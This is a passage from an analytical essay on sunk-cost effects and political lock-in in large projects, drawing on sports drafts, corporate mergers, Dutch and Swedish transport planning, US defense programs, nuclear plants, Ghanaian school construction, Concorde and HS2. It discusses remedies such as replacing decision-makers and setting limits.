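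Eyster's own theory, in *Rationalizing the Past* (2002), is that people dislike knowing that a different past choice would have been better, so they act in ways that make the past choice look right. The theory predicts a sunk-cost effect after people spend too much and the opposite effect after they spend too little. For example, a firm that built too small a factory might advertise too little, so that the factory seems to have been the right size. Someone who only hated waste would have no reason to do that. Such behavior in the field would be evidence of self-justification that slow learning could not easily explain.

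Leeds and colleagues instead used regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. From 1995, first-round picks in the NBA draft received guaranteed three-year contracts on a fixed pay scale, while second-round picks usually had shorter, cheaper contracts that often carried no guarantee. The last player picked in the first round and the first picked in the second are probably about equally good, but the first-round player's team has committed much more money. Among 409 players drafted between 1995 and 2005, those just above the cutoff got no more playing time than those just below it, and where the differences were significant, which was rare, they got less. The study also found no effect at the cutoff between the highest picks, which the league assigns partly by lottery, and the rest of the first round.

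This is good evidence against a strong effect of guaranteed money, but it doesn't refute the earlier studies, because a gradual advantage of 14 minutes per place would barely show up as a jump at one cutoff. The comparison between rounds could also hide some favoritism toward the first round, since about half of second-round players never play in the league and those who do may be unusually good. Leeds and colleagues found no jump in measured performance at the cutoff, which makes this less likely.

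The same method produced a different result in American football. *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in the National Football League* compares players drafted on either side of the cutoff between the first two rounds. First-round players cost their teams more and were no more productive, yet a 10% higher salary-cap cost led to 2.7 more starts. One possible reason for the difference is that basketball has detailed statistics for every player, while a football lineman's contribution is harder to measure, so a coach's prior opinion has more influence.

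The University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019) reports on a study in which higher-paid basketball players played slightly more than lower-paid players who performed equally well. One of the researchers wondered whether teams kept expensive players off the bench to avoid looking wasteful. But a high salary, like a high draft pick, may also reflect skills that the statistics miss.

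### Companies that paid more by accident

A better test would change the price of something after the buyer has committed to it, for reasons unrelated to its quality. Guenzel found such a situation in company mergers.

In many mergers, the buyer pays with its own shares. Under a fixed exchange ratio, the two companies agree on a number of shares, and the dollar price then moves with the buyer's share price until the deal closes. Suppose two buyers each agree to pay 10 million shares, worth $10 apiece, for similar businesses. Before the deals close, a rising stock market lifts the first buyer's shares by 4%, and a falling market later lowers the second's by 4.5%. The first buyer pays $104 million and the second $95.5 million, although both signed the same terms.

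A buyer's share price can also move for reasons connected with the deal, for example because investors think it was a mistake. Guenzel therefore used only the part of the change that came from the market as a whole. He compared acquisitions from the same year that had different market moves between signing and closing. Neither company controlled these moves, so they work much like a random change in the price.

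Guenzel then searched newspapers and news wires for divestitures, cases in which the buyer later sold the business, among American acquisitions since 1980. He collected the exact terms of the acquisitions that ended in divestiture and of similar ones in which the buyer had kept the business. The median acquisition cost $99 million.

Companies were less likely to sell an acquired business if market movements had happened to raise the price they paid for it. A market change at the 75th percentile rather than the 25th, a difference of 8.5 percentage points, reduced the rate of divestiture by 8% to 9%. If 10 in 100 comparable companies would otherwise have sold in a given period, about 9 would. Guenzel compares this to the effect of moving from the 50th to the 65th percentile of stock performance after the merger.

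Guenzel tested the main alternative explanations for this link. A rising market might make companies keep acquisitions for reasons unrelated to the price, perhaps because business is good. If so, a market rise that left the price unchanged should have the same effect. He ran two placebo tests of this, one using market moves after the deal had closed and the other using deals that fixed the price in dollars, so that the number of shares adjusted instead. Neither kind of market move predicted divestiture.

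Companies rarely withdrew after the market rose, so the result probably doesn't come from buyers abandoning doubtful deals when the price increased and completing only the good ones. The result also held without the deals most likely to have collapsed.

The evidence also does not fit McAfee and colleagues' argument that past spending can matter by leaving less money for alternatives. The buyers paid in shares and kept their cash. Guenzel found the effect was stronger in companies with easy access to money than in those without it, the opposite of what we would expect if tight budgets were the cause. Financial pressure apparently made managers less willing to hold on to an expensive mistake.

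The effect was also 30% to 50% weaker after the chief executive who had made the acquisition left. This is the closest the field evidence comes to testing whether a newcomer would continue. Earlier researchers had noticed that companies often sell an acquired business after a change of chief executive, but the new leader may have different beliefs, or the board may have wanted a new strategy. Neither reason explains well why an accidental price would matter less after the change, as Guenzel found.

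This partly supports self-justification. If self-justification were the whole cause, a new chief executive should not care what the predecessor paid, yet between half and 70% of the effect remained, equivalent to about 4% to 6% fewer divestitures. Directors who approved the deal may still have been on the board, and the successor could also have been influenced by a dislike of waste. Guenzel found no sign that the effect was stronger among younger chief executives, who have longer careers to protect. It was stronger among those he considered likely to be less sophisticated, judging by company size and education. He concludes that managers' psychology is an important cause, though he does not rule out that some were responding to sunk-cost thinking on their boards.

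The harm to shareholders is harder to measure, because companies seldom publish the prices and cash flows needed to calculate it. Guenzel estimated when each company would have sold if the price had not risen, and found that companies did worse than expected between that date and the actual sale. The shortfall was mostly limited to companies for which the business was a large part of the whole. The delay may have caused it, but so may other problems at a struggling company.

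### An effect that survives, but a small one

The merger study gives the most reliable estimate of the sunk-cost effect among experienced managers, because chance set the price. But keeping an acquired business, which already works and can be sold, is more like using something already bought than like paying for the next stage of a railway. The study shows that managers are slower to give up businesses that cost them more, but not that they put more new money into them.

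Giving up about a tenth less often would matter across thousands of decisions, but it would rarely determine whether a single project continues when its remaining cost is far above its benefit. The accidental price changes were modest, however, and managers of a project at twice its budget face a much larger shock. Nobody can safely extend the estimate that far, because a larger overrun might bring more public embarrassment but would also bring more evidence of failure.

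The conflicting results make more sense if sunk costs have two effects. Past spending makes stopping feel like a waste or an admission of error, which encourages people to continue. It can also leave them poorer and more afraid of another loss, which encourages them to stop. In Negrini and colleagues' experiment, this second effect could operate fully because participants were risking money they would otherwise have kept. A theatergoer who has paid for a ticket risks nothing further by going. A chief executive who has paid with the company's shares feels little of this pressure to stop but may feel a good deal of pressure to continue.

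An experiment could test this account by having participants run a project for real payoffs and varying the first investment as before. Half the participants would pay for that investment themselves. A sponsor would pay for the other half, so that everyone in the second group had the same amount left to risk. If fear of further loss caused the reversal, larger first investments should discourage the first group but not the second. If the second group became more willing to continue as the sponsor's investment grew, the ordinary sunk-cost effect would still occur with real money. The experimenters could then replace some participants halfway through to see how much of the effect disappeared.

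## At what moment a project becomes irreversible

The companies that Guenzel studied had already paid for the businesses they were slow to sell, and the basketball teams had already used their draft picks. A government may lose its freedom to cancel a railway much earlier, while it is still only a plan. If so, past spending is a poor measure of how hard a project will be to stop.

Cantarelli and colleagues argued for this view in 2010, using two Dutch railways as cases. The Betuweroute, a freight line of about 160 kilometers from the port of Rotterdam toward Germany, opened in 2007. The HSL-South is the Dutch part of the high-speed line from Amsterdam to Brussels and Paris, and its first section opened in 2009. For each line, they distinguished the formal decision to build, which parliament takes, from the real decision to build, an earlier and informal moment after which the people involved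 can no longer withdraw. They tested for lock-in by looking for four indicators.

| Indicator | What counts as evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Going ahead although the time or money already invested has brought no results | The cabinet pressed parliament not to let the Betuweroute decision take any longer |
| Need for justification | Support that survives contrary evidence and public criticism | Politicians feared losing credibility if they changed their minds about the Betuweroute |
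| Escalating commitment | A fixation on one outcome, earlier agreements, strategic behavior or political motives | The minister wanted to publish the plan that included the HSL-South before she left office |
| Inflexibility and closed alternatives | Ignoring new information or other options | The cabinet insisted on a speed of 300 km/h for the HSL-South without a clear justification |

### How the Betuweroute entered policy

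In 1985 a committee on the future of Rotterdam's port suggested that a line the railway company NS planned to close should become a freight route. In 1990 the government put the line into its national transport plan. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's 2000 report *Beleidsinformatie Betuweroute*, this plan was only indicative, and planners had to study the need for each project and the alternatives before anyone decided to build. The transport minister told parliament in December 1990 that she had not yet made a final decision.

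Research into whether to build the line never caught up with the preparations for it. Dozens of people at NS were working on the line, while only one person at the ministry worked full-time on the decision until mid-1992. Minutes of the project's steering group show that its members assumed the line would be built and hardly ever discussed whether the country needed it. Cantarelli and colleagues write that planners never fully considered inland shipping, and looked at other options, such as heavier use of existing track, too late or not seriously. A parliamentary inquiry later found that the line had been proposed as a solution before there was a problem for it to solve. According to the Tijdelijke Commissie Infrastructuurprojecten's *Reconstructie Betuweroute* (2004), port interests and NS had long wanted such a line, and they seized the opportunity when more money for infrastructure was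 on its way.

In December 1991 the government put the project into a special procedure for projects of national importance, which ends in a binding "key planning decision". It published the first part on 16 April 1992 (Dutch cabinet, 1993) and at the same time ordered more research on whether the line was justified. Cantarelli and colleagues date the formal decision to 1996, but they place the real decision here, because the government had taken its first steps toward carrying out the project without a clear case for it. They quote the inquiry's finding that the procedure made the decision harder to reverse, as the cabinet intended.

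The HSL-South followed a similar course. In 1986 the ministers of four countries agreed to develop a high-speed network, and international talks then settled that the Dutch part would need mostly new track, suitable for 300 km/h. Cantarelli and colleagues again date the real decision to 1992 and the formal one to 1996.

### Why the starting date changes the overrun

A cost overrun is the final cost divided by an earlier estimate, minus one. The final cost of a finished railway is fixed, so its overrun depends on which estimate is used. The estimates in this table, in billions of euros, are calculated from the final costs and overruns that Cantarelli and colleagues report.

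| Line | 1992 estimate | 1996 estimate | Final cost | Overrun from 1996 | Overrun from 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betuweroute | 2.83 | 4.14 | 4.66 | 12.7% | 64.6% |
| HSL-South | 1.42 | 3.41 | 7.17 | 110% | 404% |

Between 1992 and 1996 the Betuweroute's estimate rose by 46%, and the HSL-South's by 140%. Measuring from 1996 leaves those increases out.

Choosing a date therefore requires a judgment about when the government could still refuse the project. If parliament was free to refuse the Betuweroute in 1996, it approved a line costing about €4.1 billion, and the final cost was close to that. If the line's supporters had already won in 1992, they won with an estimate of €2.8 billion, and the 12.7% overrun measured from 1996 leaves out most of the underestimate.

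The 1990 plan put the cost lower still, at 2.3 billion guilders, or about €1.1 billion, according to *Incentives and politics* (Van Wee, 2022). That is less than a quarter of the final cost, before adjusting for inflation. In 1994 Van Wee, one of Cantarelli's co-authors, published an estimate of about 10 billion guilders, or €4.5 billion, based on the cost of other projects. An official later told him that she had not slept for two nights because she was afraid that politicians would read the article and the line would be in danger. This is the recollection of a critic of the project, but it suggests that a realistic figure was in print before the formal decision and made no difference.

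The 1992 and 1996 estimates were also for somewhat different railways. The inquiry found that two parties that joined the government in 1994 obtained more than 800 million guilders (about €360 million) of extra measures along the Betuweroute, such as tunnels and environmental protection. If the 1996 estimate included all of these measures, they explain over a quarter of the increase since 1992. Some additions should have been in the early estimate. Van Wee says that the first designs did not meet noise limits dating from 1978, and he suspects that the planners left out noise barriers on purpose to keep the estimate low, though he cannot prove it.

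Early commitment explains less of the cost increase on the HSL-South than on the Betuweroute. About 70% of the Betuweroute's increase since 1992 came before the formal decision, compared with only about a third of the HSL-South's. The remaining €3.8 billion of the HSL-South's increase came after 1996. Cantarelli and colleagues attribute part of this to lock-in during the project itself, such as a detailed reference design that left contractors little room to find cheaper solutions, but they also mention contractors' low bids.

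### Commitment before construction

Front loading depends on spending money early. But neither Dutch line was under construction in 1992, so construction cannot explain why the government was committed to them. Cantarelli and colleagues point to agreements, public positions and discarded alternatives.

International agreements, early political support and discarded alternatives affect what will happen if the government withdraws, whereas sunk costs do not. In 1992 the Dutch and German ministers signed the Warnemünde agreement on connecting their rail networks, and breaking it could have damaged relations with Germany. Several political parties backed the Betuweroute early on, when they knew little about its effects, and van Wee notes that Dutch politicians who change their position after that look unreliable. Both the diplomatic damage and the loss of credibility belong in the termination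 cost. Discarding alternatives instead makes it look as though the government would have no other option if it withdrew.

Before anyone has spent anything, a government that knows the tunnel will lose 100 overall will go ahead only if it thinks it would lose more than 100 by withdrawing. Suppose a minister puts the damage from breaking a treaty at 40, the loss of a coalition partner at 50 and her own embarrassment at 30. She would lose 120 by withdrawing, so she builds. But if only the treaty matters to the country, it would lose 40 by withdrawing and 100 by building.

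Suppose an honest appraisal puts the gain from a railway at 10, while better waterways would bring a gain of 30. A government that has studied only the railway will compare it with doing nothing and build it. It will end up 20 worse off than if it had improved the waterways, even if the railway comes in exactly on budget.

Cantarelli and colleagues rightly count the years that officials spend on planning as a sunk cost, but it is hard to tell whether those years influenced the cabinet. When the cabinet told parliament that postponement was undesirable, it may have been thinking of the years already spent or of the harm from further delay, and only the first would be a sunk-cost argument. The distinction matters for remedies, because telling ministers to ignore past spending might weaken the sunk-cost effect, but it would not make a treaty easier to break or produce a study of the waterways.

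### Whether 1992 was the point of no return

Cantarelli and colleagues say that withdrawing from the Betuweroute was no longer an option once the planning procedure had begun. But they also say that when later decisions were made about both lines, the government could still have withdrawn because construction had not started. The two statements are consistent only if "no longer an option" means politically unacceptable, and the paper gives little direct evidence of what politicians would have accepted.

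The official record suggests a slower process. The Rekenkamer found that the choice was complete only when parliament approved the key planning decision in April 1994, not when the procedure began. After that, later stages of the procedure no longer had to show that the line was necessary. The Rekenkamer also treats 1994 as the year of the decision to build, so even the formal date is debatable.

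Parliament then had two more chances to stop the project. The government that took office in 1994 included two parties that had objected to the line while in opposition, and it appointed a commission to reconsider the project. Parliament approved the line again in June 1995. In 1998, after eight professors had criticized the line, parliament rejected motions to cancel or delay it.

Politicians kept reopening the question and kept approving the line, which could count against the lock-in theory, but they may not have been free to refuse. The Tijdelijke Commissie Infrastructuurprojecten describes how the liberal party VVD voted against the plan in 1993, joined the government a year later and then supported the line because opposing it would have threatened the coalition. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Betuweroute* (1995), the record of a debate in the lower house, the minister also said that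 a motion to allow a wider choice of routes would mean completely revising the planning decision, which the government thought would take too long. Each approval seems to have made the next refusal harder, which fits the evidence better than the project becoming irreversible all at once in April 1992.

The choice of cases weakens the theory further. Cantarelli and colleagues picked two large, well-documented railway lines that were finished or nearly so. Once a railway is built, it is easy to read its early agreements and preferred design as signs that nobody could have stopped it, but good projects have these too. To show that the indicators predict lock-in, the researchers would also need to study projects that had the same indicators but were cancelled. They tried to ask politicians when they had felt that there was no way back, but van Wee reports that the team gave up because so few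 replied.

For *Perceived risk of lock-in in the front-end phase of major transportation projects*, Cantarelli, Oglethorpe and van Wee (2021) approached 154 current and former politicians about the Betuweroute railway, and 15 took part. Each ranked a set of statements about the line from "disagree most" to "agree most", and the researchers grouped people with similar rankings. Two of the four groups thought planners had not given the alternatives a fair chance. A third thought the case for the line was weak and too much had been invested to withdraw. The fourth, nearly all from governing parties, saw no lock-in and considered the line necessary.

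Cantarelli and colleagues conclude that decision-makers do not accurately assess the risk of lock-in. They assume that the Betuweroute was locked in, which is why they chose to study it. A politician who denies the lock-in may have failed to notice it, or may have supported the line on its merits. The participants generally dismissed self-justification as a cause, but people are unlikely to report this motive in themselves, particularly decades later.

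### Evidence from hundreds of projects

In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, Eliasson (2024) followed 292 Swedish transport projects through the national investment plans of 2010, 2014, 2018 and 2022, adjusting their costs for rising construction prices. A project enters the twelve-year plan while its design is still vague, and the government must approve it again at each later stage before construction starts.

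Cost estimates for projects in Sweden's transport plan rose by almost 60% on average between a project's first appearance in the plan and when it was ready to build, but by only about 7% from the go-ahead to completion. When the Swedish Transport Administration proposes a revision of the plan, it usually drops only a few projects and often none. Eliasson concludes that the decision to include a project in the plan is in effect final, although officials know least about its costs then.

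This is much stronger evidence than the two railways, because the projects were not chosen for how they turned out. But a low cancellation rate does not prove lock-in. Cost estimates for half of the projects rose by 20% or less before construction, and many of those projects may still have been worth building. A minority with enormous increases raised the average, and a decision-maker who was free to stop should have reconsidered those.

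Eliasson also explains how early commitment can raise costs. Once nobody expects a cancellation, landowners and municipalities whose cooperation the project needs can demand expensive additions. The Dutch inquiry found something similar on the Betuweroute, where the cabinet overcame local resistance by paying for changes to the line. Commitment does not always raise costs this way. Eliasson cites a study of Italian projects in which the large overruns came during construction.

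Some commitments were also reversed. The Warnemünde agreement covered a northeastern branch of the Betuweroute as well as the main line, but in 1999 ministers dropped the branch because its costs were high compared with its benefits and they had set aside no money for it. Van Wee describes a fast railway to the northern Netherlands, on which the northern provinces had some kind of early commitment. After two cost-benefit analyses found that the railway would cost much more than it was worth, the government decided against it and gave the north other financial compensation.

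## How often failing projects are stopped, and what stops them

Much of the case for lock-in rests on projects like Concorde and the Shoreham nuclear plant, which are famous because their owners kept paying. Such projects show that lock-in happens but not how often, since projects dropped early are less likely to become well known. Few people outside the Netherlands, for example, have heard of the fast railway to the north that the Dutch government dropped while it was still a plan.

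Suppose 200 projects go wrong. Their owners stop 150 of them after spending 10 million on each, and let the other 50 continue until each has lost a billion. Those 50 account for 97% of the money lost, and probably for nearly all the newspaper stories and case studies. A researcher who collected famous failures would conclude that owners hardly ever stop failing projects, although these owners stopped three out of four.

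Counting cancellations avoids this bias, but the count should include only troubled projects, since owners aren't expected to cancel healthy ones. Some troubled projects are also past their lock-in point, so their owners are right to finish them. A high cancellation rate is therefore good evidence that lock-in is weak, but a low one could mean either that owners are trapped or that they are right to continue.

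### Weapons, reactors and software

The Nunn-McCurdy Act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when a weapons program's cost per unit passes certain thresholds. A breach is critical when that cost rises more than 25% above the current official estimate, or more than 50% above the original one.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed these breaches in *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011). It found 74 in 47 programs since 1997, according to Serbu, a reporter at Federal News Network. Eighteen programs had breached more than once, including a satellite program that had breached four times. The auditors could identify only one program that the Pentagon had cancelled because of repeated breaches, the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, though the Pentagon had ended others over cost on its own initiative.

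In 2009 Congress tightened the law to require the Pentagon to end a program after a critical breach unless it certifies that the program should continue. POGO's *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight* counts four terminations under the law among 37 programs with breaches since 2007. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* counts 37 breaches, 24 of them critical. Four terminations would be 11% of all breaches, or 17% of the critical ones. The programs that continued include the F-35 and the Sentinel nuclear missile, which the defense secretary kept after its cost rose by 81%.

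This may be weaker evidence of lock-in than it looks, because a program can have a breach without failing. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* found that more than half of the breaches between 2012 and 2021 came during production, and that some followed directly from a decision to buy fewer units. Suppose an aircraft costs $20 billion to develop and $100 million each to build. If the Pentagon buys 200, each costs $200 million including its share of development. If it buys only 100, each costs $300 million, a rise of 50%, even though nobody underestimated any of the costs. The development money has already been spent by then, so the next aircraft still costs $100 million and may be well worth buying.

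Electric utilities were much more willing to give up on nuclear reactors. They cancelled nearly half of the roughly 250 reactors they ordered in the United States between the 1950s and 2008, including every one ordered from 1974 to 1978. Many of these existed only on paper, so cancelling them cost little. But Public Service Indiana abandoned its Marble Hill plant in 1984 after spending about $2.5 billion, and two South Carolina utilities stopped building a pair of reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The owners of the nearly complete Zimmer plant in Ohio converted it to burn coal, and much of their spending therefore kept some value.

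Utilities had a reason to stop that the Pentagon lacks, because state commissions could refuse to let them charge customers for a wasteful plant and lenders could refuse them more money. These are hard budget constraints, in Kornai's terms, and they probably explain more of the difference between the two than managers' attitudes to waste do.

Estimates of how often software projects are cancelled vary by survey. The Standish Group, a consultancy, reported in 1994 that organizations had cancelled 31% of their software projects before completion. The researchers Khaled El Emam and Güneş Koru later surveyed managers and found rates of about 16% in 2005 and 12% in 2007. Their figures deserve more trust because Standish did not explain how it chose its projects. Abandoned software leaves no site to restore, so termination costs alone would suggest a rate higher than 12% to 16%. However, that rate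 covers all projects, including healthy ones, so the rate among failing projects must be higher.

### Half-built schools in Ghana

Governments can also stop projects that they ought to finish. In *The Political Economy of Unfinished Development Projects*, Martin Williams asks why Ghana's districts leave so many schools and latrines half-built when voters and politicians both want them. He built a database of more than 14,000 small projects from local governments' annual reports for 2011 to 2013. He estimated that districts never complete a third of the projects they start, and that these unfinished projects consume nearly a fifth of all local government investment.

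Most of these projects were probably worth finishing. If a school costs 100 and is worth 150, a district that has already spent 60 can finish it for another 40, so abandoning it gives up a net gain of 110. The school was past its lock-in point before construction began, because it was worth more than its full cost, and the district still stopped.

Williams (2015), in *Bricks-and-mortar institutions matter*, found that the longer a district's project went unfinished, the less likely the district was to complete it. This is odd, since a classroom that lacks only a roof should be easier to complete than one that lacks walls.

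Williams argues that local politicians leave projects unfinished because they cannot commit to a list of priorities. Suppose a council has three members, A, B and C, and 100 to spend each year. Each member wants a school that takes two payments of 50. In the first year, A and B vote together to start their schools. In the second, C offers to finish B's school if B will help start C's. In the third, B wants a clinic and offers to finish C's school in return for C's support. Each bargain suits the two members who make it, but A's school stays half-built. Williams found evidence consistent with this kind of theory and inconsistent with explanations based on corruption or on politicians rewarding their supporters. He also found that better fiscal institutions raise completion rates.

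The estimate of a third is uncertain. Few districts give projects tracking numbers, so Williams matched them by hand and could trace only 34% of the unfinished ones into the following year. An untraced project might have been abandoned, or finished and left out of the next report. He therefore calculated completion rates in three ways, which give widely different results after the first year. His main figures come from the middle method, which treats untraced projects as missing.

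Ghana's experience suggests that spending alone doesn't protect a project. The Dutch railways had the backing of a ministry, a port and several political parties, while a village school has a few hundred families and one council member. Ghana's experience also complicates reform, because a rule that makes projects easier to stop would suit a country that finishes too many bad railways but might harm one that abandons too many good schools.

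### Four large projects compared

Based on the lock-in formula, the table shows what each owner had spent, what stopping would cost and what the assets would sell for. It also shows who wanted each project to continue.

| Project and decision | Spent by then | Termination cost | Salvage value | Main backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde, continued in 1964 | A small part of the final cost | A possible damages claim by France | Almost none | French government, aircraft makers and unions |
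| Shoreham, abandoned in 1989 | The whole construction cost | Dismantling the reactor | Little | The utility and the federal government |
| Super Collider, cancelled in 1993 | About $2 billion of more than $11 billion | $640 million | Little | Physicists, Texas politicians and the Clinton administration |
| HS2 north of Birmingham, cancelled in 2023 | About £2.3 billion of nearly £40 billion | Up to £100 million to clear sites | Land to sell or keep | Northern cities and the rail industry |

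Britain stayed in the Concorde project in 1964 because of legal risk rather than past spending, although some writers call the sunk-cost effect the Concorde fallacy. Britain and France had agreed by treaty in 1962 to build the airliner together, at an estimated cost of £150 million to £170 million. A new Labour government wanted to withdraw while most of the spending was still ahead, but its lawyers warned that France could sue for heavy damages. Britain itself had wanted strict treaty terms, for fear that France would pull out. Development eventually cost more than £1 billion, and only 14 aircraft entered airline service, all with the two countries' national airlines. Sunk costs may have mattered more in the 1970s, when other airlines gave up their options to buy and most of the money had been spent.

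The Long Island Lighting Company finished the Shoreham nuclear plant but then gave it up. Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, studied the case because almost all research on escalation had been about individuals, and they wanted a theory that fit organizations. The company could not easily open the plant because Suffolk County had decided that the area could not be evacuated safely after an accident, and New York State backed the county. In 1989, the same year federal regulators licensed the plant to run at full power, the company agreed to hand it to the state for one dollar in exchange for years of higher electricity rates.

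Once construction was complete, opening the plant was the better choice under the lock-in formula unless the risk of an accident outweighed the value of its electricity. Whether it did is still disputed. The company changed its decision because an opponent could keep the plant closed and a settlement moved much of the loss to the company's customers. Such compensation can make a project easier to stop, but it also gives other companies reason to expect that somebody else may pay for their mistakes.

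The Superconducting Super Collider was to be an 87-kilometer underground ring in Texas in which physicists would smash protons together. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $11 billion in 1993. Congress then cancelled it, after the builders had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometers of tunnel, and set aside $640 million to close it down. Finishing it would have cost at least another $9 billion. Ignoring salvage value and subtracting the $640 million closing cost, finishing was worthwhile only if the collider's benefits exceeded about $8.4 billion. Before construction, the benefits would have had to exceed the full $11 billion, so the money already spent had made the project easier to justify, but not by enough to persuade Congress.

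The collider had weak political protection for its size. Many states had competed to host it, and their representatives lost interest once Texas won. It also lacked the foreign partners its backers had hoped would pay a share. In June 1993 the House came within one vote of ending the space station, which did have foreign partners and contracts in many states. One vote is weak evidence of why the station survived, but the comparison fits the view that treaties and widely spread jobs make projects politically harder to stop.

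### The two halves of HS2

Britain has cancelled one part of HS2 and kept the other, and the two can be compared because they had the same ministry and builder. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak cancelled the line north of Birmingham in October 2023 because of its rising cost. The National Audit Office's *HS2* (2024) put total spending by March 2024 at £30.1 billion in 2019 prices, of which £27.8 billion had gone on the line from London to Birmingham. The other £2.3 billion or so had gone on the northern sections, mostly for land and preparation.

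Stopping the cancelled parts of High Speed Two was cheap. According to the National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026), HS2 Ltd at first expected to spend about £100 million on repairing land, including more than 1,000 boreholes. It now expects to spend under £40 million, partly because ministers have decided to keep some of the land. Between the West Midlands and Leeds, the government plans to sell about 560 properties and hopes to recover the roughly £170 million it paid for them. It must first offer about 350 of them to their previous owners.

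Sunak promised to move £36 billion freed by the cancellation to other transport schemes, including £8 billion for filling potholes, according to The Guardian's *Reduced HS2 will push up fares to north report finds* (2024). HS2 Ltd, which had the most to lose, took no part in the decision. Promising the money to other projects creates supporters for a cancellation, much as a new clinic can win votes away from a half-built school in Ghana.

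The estimated cost of cancelling HS2's London to Birmingham section is much higher. In 2023 the government put it at around £11 billion. By 2026 the estimate had risen to between £33 billion and £58 billion, compared with £46.8 billion to £61.7 billion to finish the section. The auditors attribute the rise to further construction, which added to the work of clearing up, and to changes in HS2 Ltd's data and assumptions.

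A high cancellation cost can make a poor project look worth continuing. Suppose finishing a project costs another 50 and brings benefits of 40, a benefit-cost ratio of 0.8. If cancelling costs 30, continuing costs only 20 more than stopping, and the ratio becomes 2. If cancelling actually costs 5, continuing costs 45 more, the ratio is 0.9, and the government should stop. The official ratio for HS2 rose from 1.2 in 2020 to between 1.5 and 6.4 in 2026, even though the railway became much more expensive. If ministers had known the present costs in 2020, the ratio would have been 0.3 to 0.4.

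The decision to finish therefore depends on an estimate that, according to the National Audit Office, has no comparable benchmark. The Department for Transport based it on the minimum needed to leave sites lawful, safe, stable and acceptable to local people, and noted that demolishing nearly complete structures could cost more than completing the railway. The department says ministers relied only on the advice that the ratio exceeded 1.5, not on the top of the range. Even if the estimate is several billion pounds too high, the northern leg was still different, with boreholes and empty houses rather than viaducts, tunnels and contractors to compensate.

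The northern leg may also come back. In January 2026 the government announced a new line between Birmingham and Manchester, though the Treasury said it would not be "a reinstatement of HS2" (The Railway Magazine, *Plans for new Birmingham-Manchester rail line announced*). But Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, promised to restore the northern leg, with councils and businesses sharing the cost (Railway-News, *Andy Burnham pledges to reinstate northern leg of HS2*). Burnham is now prime minister, and *Inside The Government's Plan To Restore HS2's Birmingham-Manchester Link* (Vickers, 2026) reports that his government is working out how and when to do it. Work on the southern section continues. In November, HS2 Ltd announced that its machines had dug half of the last tunnel into London (*HS2 tunnel boring machines reach halfway on journey to Euston*, 2026).

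Keeping the land makes a cancelled line easier to restart, which is an advantage if the line is worth building and a drawback if it is not. Some backers will keep arguing for the project, and they have a stronger case if the government still holds the route.

### Changing who decides

If self-justification keeps failing projects going, a new manager should find it easier to stop them. Barry Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput tested this outside the laboratory in a 1997 study that followed 132 California banks over nine years. After senior managers left, banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans.

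It is hard to tell whether new managers cause write-offs, because a bank with many bad loans is more likely to replace its managers. New managers also have their own reason to write loans off, since they can blame the losses on their predecessors and take credit for any money later recovered. If a loan of 100 will really return 60, the old manager may value it at 90 and the new one at 40. Guenzel's merger study avoids part of this problem, since the accidental price that a company had paid mattered less after the chief executive left.

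A bank can also hand a loan to another officer without dismissing anyone. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley found that this helps, as does closer monitoring, but that some officers kept rating risky borrowers as safe to avoid both. Whether the policy reduces total lending to weak borrowers depends on how many officers do this. For example, if officers would lend 20% more to each weak borrower without the policy, it might lead honest officers to lend no more and those who avoid downgrading to lend 30% more. Total lending would then grow by less than 20% as long as officers misrated fewer than two-thirds of the weak borrowers. But the bank would have bad loans on its books that look good, which is a separate danger.

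Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested two recommended remedies in a working organization, because most of the evidence for them came from students. They found conditional support for having someone other than the original decision-maker make later decisions, but no support for the other remedy, reducing the risk of project failure.

Replacing the decision-maker removes only the reasons to continue that come from pride and reputation. A new minister who inherits HS2, the London to Birmingham railway, faces the same remaining costs and the same contractors. This may be why the project has outlasted several prime ministers and transport secretaries.

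### Limits and outside review

An owner can decide in advance when to stop a project. In experiments that Itamar Simonson and Staw published in 1992, people put less into a losing course of action if they had first set a minimum target and agreed to change policy if they missed it. Chip Heath found in 1995 that people who set a budget often stop once it is spent, even when spending a little more would be worthwhile. In his account, people escalate mainly when they set no budget or cannot track their spending. Both studies tested individuals, who had no contractors or voters to satisfy.

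A limit on spending can come too late. In the tunnel example, with a true cost of 250 and a benefit of 150, a rule to stop once spending reaches 120 would lose 20, because finishing would cost only another 130. A limit on the forecast total cost works better. If officials learn after spending 40 that the tunnel will cost 250, finishing would cost another 210 for a benefit of 150, so a rule that ends the project when the forecast passes 150 would save 60. This rule depends on an accurate forecast, so a promoter who controls the forecast can still defeat it.

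Promoters can also move the limit. Before 2006 the Pentagon could reset a weapon's official cost estimate and measure later increases from the new figure. If it did so after each increase, a program estimated at 100 could rise by 20% three times, to 120, 144 and then 173, without ever exceeding its latest estimate by 25%. Congress then required increases to be measured against the original estimate as well, so the third increase would now be a critical breach.

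The 2009 change made termination the default unless the defense secretary certifies the program. Feldman and Wong found that students were more inclined to continue a project when it would close unless they authorized more money, and the law now puts the secretary in that position. The secretary also runs the department that wants the program. Both are plausible reasons for the small number of terminations, though nobody has compared similar programs under the old and new rules.

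Outside review has a mixed record. Two cost-benefit analyses helped to end the railway to the northern Netherlands, but the commission that reconsidered the Betuweroute did not stop it. By February 2026 the department and HS2 Ltd had accepted 124 recommendations from four reviews of HS2 and carried out 45. The recommendations cover governance, cost control, contracts and skills, so they are mostly about how to run the project better, not whether to go ahead with it. In 2024 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee called the shortened railway very poor value for money, but the committee can only advise.

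The Super Collider had a stronger form of review, because Congress could refuse the money and had little part in running the project. For HS2, the company building the railway estimated the cost of cancelling it, years after construction began. Ministers would have learned more from an independent estimate before each major contract, when they could still have compared the price of the work with the freedom they would give up by signing.

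## Whether private AI data center projects would be hard to stop

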